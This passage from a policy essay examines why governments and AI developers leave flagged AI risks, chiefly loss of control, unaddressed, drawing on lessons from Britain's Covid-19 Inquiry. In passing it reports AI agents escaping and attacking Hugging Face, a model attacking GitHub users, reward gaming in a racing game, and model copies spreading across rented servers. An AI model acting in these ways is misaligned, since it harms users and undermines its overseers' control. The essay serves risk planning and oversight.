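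Events in 2026 partly support this account. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer. Neither company collapsed, and investors still bought Anthropic's shares in November. So a leading developer can survive a short delay. Nobody has tried a year-long pause, which would do a developer unbearable harm if the theory is right.

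Competition is a poor excuse for leaving out cheap measures, such as the dedicated executive risk officer missing from most developers' frameworks, because hiring one would not make a developer lose to its competitors.

An agreement that bound every developer would remove the penalty for caution. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the commitment six American companies signed in September doesn't do this, because it lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Each signatory can therefore still suspect its rivals of doing less.

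### Owners and deadlines

Several organisations are usually involved in an AI system, and each can say that another is responsible. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted Kate Crawford, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, on the "accountability laundering" that followed an AI model's attack on users of GitHub, a code-storage platform. She described a "shell game" in which responsibility could lie with the designer, the deployer, the business customer or the end user, and everyone can say that they don't know yet. Governments have a similar problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, notes that many public institutions each cover one sector, while AI risks cross sectors.

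But a risk can have an owner and still go unaddressed. The British health department owned the pandemic risk for years, and three health secretaries in a row left the 2011 strategy unrevised. Hallett also found the wider structure of committees and agencies "labyrinthine", so the department's responsibility was less clear in practice than on paper.

Short planning cycles make it easier to leave a risk to a successor. A minister who pays for defences against an event with a 2 per cent chance each year has a 90 per cent chance of finishing a five-year term without seeing it happen, which makes the spending look like waste. Political priorities also change faster than governments can build most defences. Governments concentrated on AI safety at their summits in 2023 and 2024, then turned away from existential risk in Paris in 2025, as Brookings noted in *Are AI existential risks real* (2025).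 In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions even though the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

Governments can plan far ahead when they want to, as England's shoreline plans show. Short electoral cycles are also a weaker excuse for leaving risks unaddressed than they used to be, because the AI takeover that Paul Christiano warns of could come before the next British general election.

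### Unknown odds and unproven treatments

The scenario with 200 deaths shows how planners can replace an admission of ignorance with a low estimate. The government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens said an outbreak of a new infectious disease was likely, but that it could give no further estimate of likelihood or impact. The health department then based its scenario entirely on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, which produced a precise, reassuring figure that other departments planned around.

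An official can make the same mistake with AI by recording only the most likely value. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the chance of a loss of control over five years is 0.1 per cent, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 20 per cent. Her overall estimate should be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20, or about 2.1 per cent, which scores 3 on the British scale. If she enters her best guess of 0.1 per cent instead, the risk scores 1.

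There is no direct evidence that British officials have done this with AI, since they publish no likelihood for loss of control. Experts who are unsure don't always guess low, as the Delphi panel's high estimates show. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the national assessment in 2021, recommended that officials set priorities mainly by impact and preparedness, because likelihood is hard to judge. Hallett agrees. Following that advice would give loss of control considerably higher priority, but it gives planners no way to reject a danger that somebody has made up.

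The lack of a proven treatment is a more serious obstacle. Brookings gives the example of developers who trained an AI system to collect points in a racing game, expecting it to win the race. It learned to collect them by going round in circles instead. Developers have no reliable way, at any budget, to rule out mistakes like this in a system much more capable than they are.

A government without a proven response to a risk may end up using an unproven one in a hurry, as happened in the pandemic. The 2011 strategy treated measures to slow a virus as uncertain and hardly considered a lockdown. In March 2020 the government imposed one without having assessed its side effects. National output fell by 25 per cent between February and April, partly because of the lockdown.

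AI risks also have partial treatments that are cheap and well understood, such as restricting what an agent can access and rehearsing how to shut it down. Yet most of the European IT professionals in ISACA's poll didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system. The difficulty of aligning a superintelligence can't explain that, and it explains little about autonomous weapons. Armies know how to test a weapon and limit where it operates, but their governments disagree about whether to make these measures binding.

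### Is superintelligence too speculative to plan for?

Brookings argued in July 2025 that leaving some flagged risks unaddressed was good judgement, whereas the explanations above all treat it as a failure. It reasoned that superintelligence was remote and that money and researchers were limited, so policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. It repeated a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that worrying about existential risk from AI might be like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It also cited a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce general intelligence.

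Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* contends that the unknowns grow exponentially as forecasts reach further ahead, making them impractical to plan around. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) ranks AI risks by the evidence for them. It places job losses and the concentration of power on the first level because people can already observe them, and a misaligned superintelligence on the second. The essay describes the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, as still lacking empirical support after sixty years.

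Brookings based its case on there being "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Some evidence has since appeared. Sixteen months after Brookings wrote, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already warned policymakers in January 2025 that stable limits on AI's abilities were hard to find, and that for almost anything a person can do, there was a real chance that an AI would soon do it too.

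METR's estimate doesn't show that superintelligence is near. According to Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect further progress to depend on data from slow and costly real-world work. Faster research at one company doesn't refute that. But Brookings only recommended waiting. It called alignment unsolved and wrote that safety measures would become necessary as AI approached general intelligence. It based its advice to wait on a fact about AI agents that has since changed.

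### General resilience or specific plans

A planner might accept that the danger is real and still decline to write a plan for it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends policies that work whether AI turns out to be hype, an ordinary technology or something close to superintelligence. It wants governments to invest in incident reporting, spare capacity and crisis response, and to speed up defensive uses of AI. It worked on this with the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited, so the approach appeals to people with very different expectations.

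The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) also supports building on existing plans, because AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of dangers the world already faces. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly would often rather regulate the laboratories that can make viruses, or disconnect power stations from the internet, than try to limit what AI models can do. Disconnecting a power station makes it safer from criminals, hostile states and escaped AI models.

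Several witnesses to the Covid-19 Inquiry also came to prefer general capabilities. Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official, said it had been "overreliant on plans, period". Scenarios also take effort to prepare. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the risk assessments, said the secretariat didn't realistically have the capacity for several pandemic scenarios.

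But Britain thought it already had general resilience. Officials described the 2011 strategy as "ready for flu, ready for anything", but it lacked a mass system for testing people and tracing contacts. Planners don't include such a system unless they have imagined a disease that requires one. An AI emergency would also require specific preparation. A team trained for power cuts will know how to run hospitals on generators, but it probably won't know how to find copies of a model on rented servers in six countries. Planners need at least a few different scenarios to discover which general capabilities they lack, which is close to what Hallett recommended.

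### Attention and alarm

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thinks talk of doom is taking all the attention away from immediate threats (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). He may well be right about headlines and speeches, but the evidence from risk management suggests otherwise, since Britain's published entry on AI and most companies' safeguards concentrate on everyday harms.

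The objection is stronger for a small team such as the EU AI Office's evaluation unit, where time spent on loss of control reduces the time left for manipulation. Even so, much of the work overlaps. A company that records what its AI agents do and restricts their permissions protects itself against both a mistaken refund today and a worse failure later.

Critics also ask who gains from the alarm. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* accepts that Mythos made AI risk real for many people, but questions the long-term effects of how people now talk about that risk. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) treats the militarisation of AI as the real danger and expresses unease about national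 security agencies reviewing models before release. On this view, fear of superintelligence could strengthen both the armed forces and the largest developers.

A company's motive doesn't make its warning false. Some people who give the same warning have little to gain, such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic before speaking out. The Council on Foreign Relations, which sells no AI models, published the view that Anthropic had understated the danger.

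The suspicion is more useful for judging remedies. If a developer says its technology could be catastrophic and asks for independent audits that would bind it, it accepts a burden by raising the alarm. If it asks for rules that only its smaller rivals would struggle to meet, or for a race against China, there is good reason to be wary. In September, Krasodomski (2026) of Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, argued in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it become cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Such wariness does not justify leaving the risk untreated. By December, in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) was urging Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control that include the United States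 and China.

### Accepting a risk without neglecting it

A government can't act on every danger that someone describes, so it will always leave some unaddressed. It has accepted a risk rather than neglected it if it has recorded its reasons, named a person responsible for the decision, and stated what would make that person reconsider it.

The reason for leaving a flagged risk unaddressed has to be one that events could prove wrong. Brookings gave a good one in 2025, when it said that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. If a minister had recorded that as the reason for waiting, named an owner, and promised to reconsider when it stopped being true, waiting would have been justified in July 2025, and the justification would have lapsed by November 2026. MPs heard in February, roughly, that ministers keep the scenarios in the National Risk Register "under review". That statement can't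 lapse, because it doesn't depend on any claim that events could prove wrong.

Britain already has most of the necessary procedures. In an update on its response to the Inquiry, the UK government (2025) reported that the Cabinet Office now leads on each whole-system risk, such as a pandemic or a national power cut, jointly with the department responsible for it. Internal plans set out indicative thresholds at which the Cabinet Office would take charge of the response. If a new assessment finds that a risk's impact has risen substantially, that risk becomes a priority for a national exercise. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a weapon to be retested after a significant change to its software.

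An entry that accepts the risk of a sudden loss of control could be very short:

- **Reason:** existing plans for cyberattacks and power cuts cover the most likely consequences, and no model has shown that it can keep itself running outside its developer's computers.
- **Owner:** a named minister, who answers to Parliament for the decision.
- **Trigger:** a new decision within a month if a tester reports a model with that ability or an escaped agent disrupts a British public service, and in any case after a year.

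The known escapes of summer 2026 might not have set off this trigger, because OpenAI's agents were apparently still running on the company's own machines when they attacked Hugging Face. A reader who thinks the trigger should cover such cases can see exactly which words to change.

Governments often wait for a crisis before they act on a flagged risk. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how a crisis could lead to global coordination, and Covid-19 led Britain to rewrite its pandemic plans. But waiting fails if the first crisis is too severe to recover from.

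The Federation of American Scientists suggests tying decisions to a few early indicators, including how long AI systems can work by themselves and how much AI research they do. It also wants policymakers to ask what evidence would change their minds and whether it will arrive in time to act. Suppose a response team takes 18 months to recruit and train, but tests would reveal the dangerous ability only six months before a serious escape. If recruitment began only after those tests, the team would be ready a year too late. Policymakers would have to choose an earlier indicator or start recruiting now.
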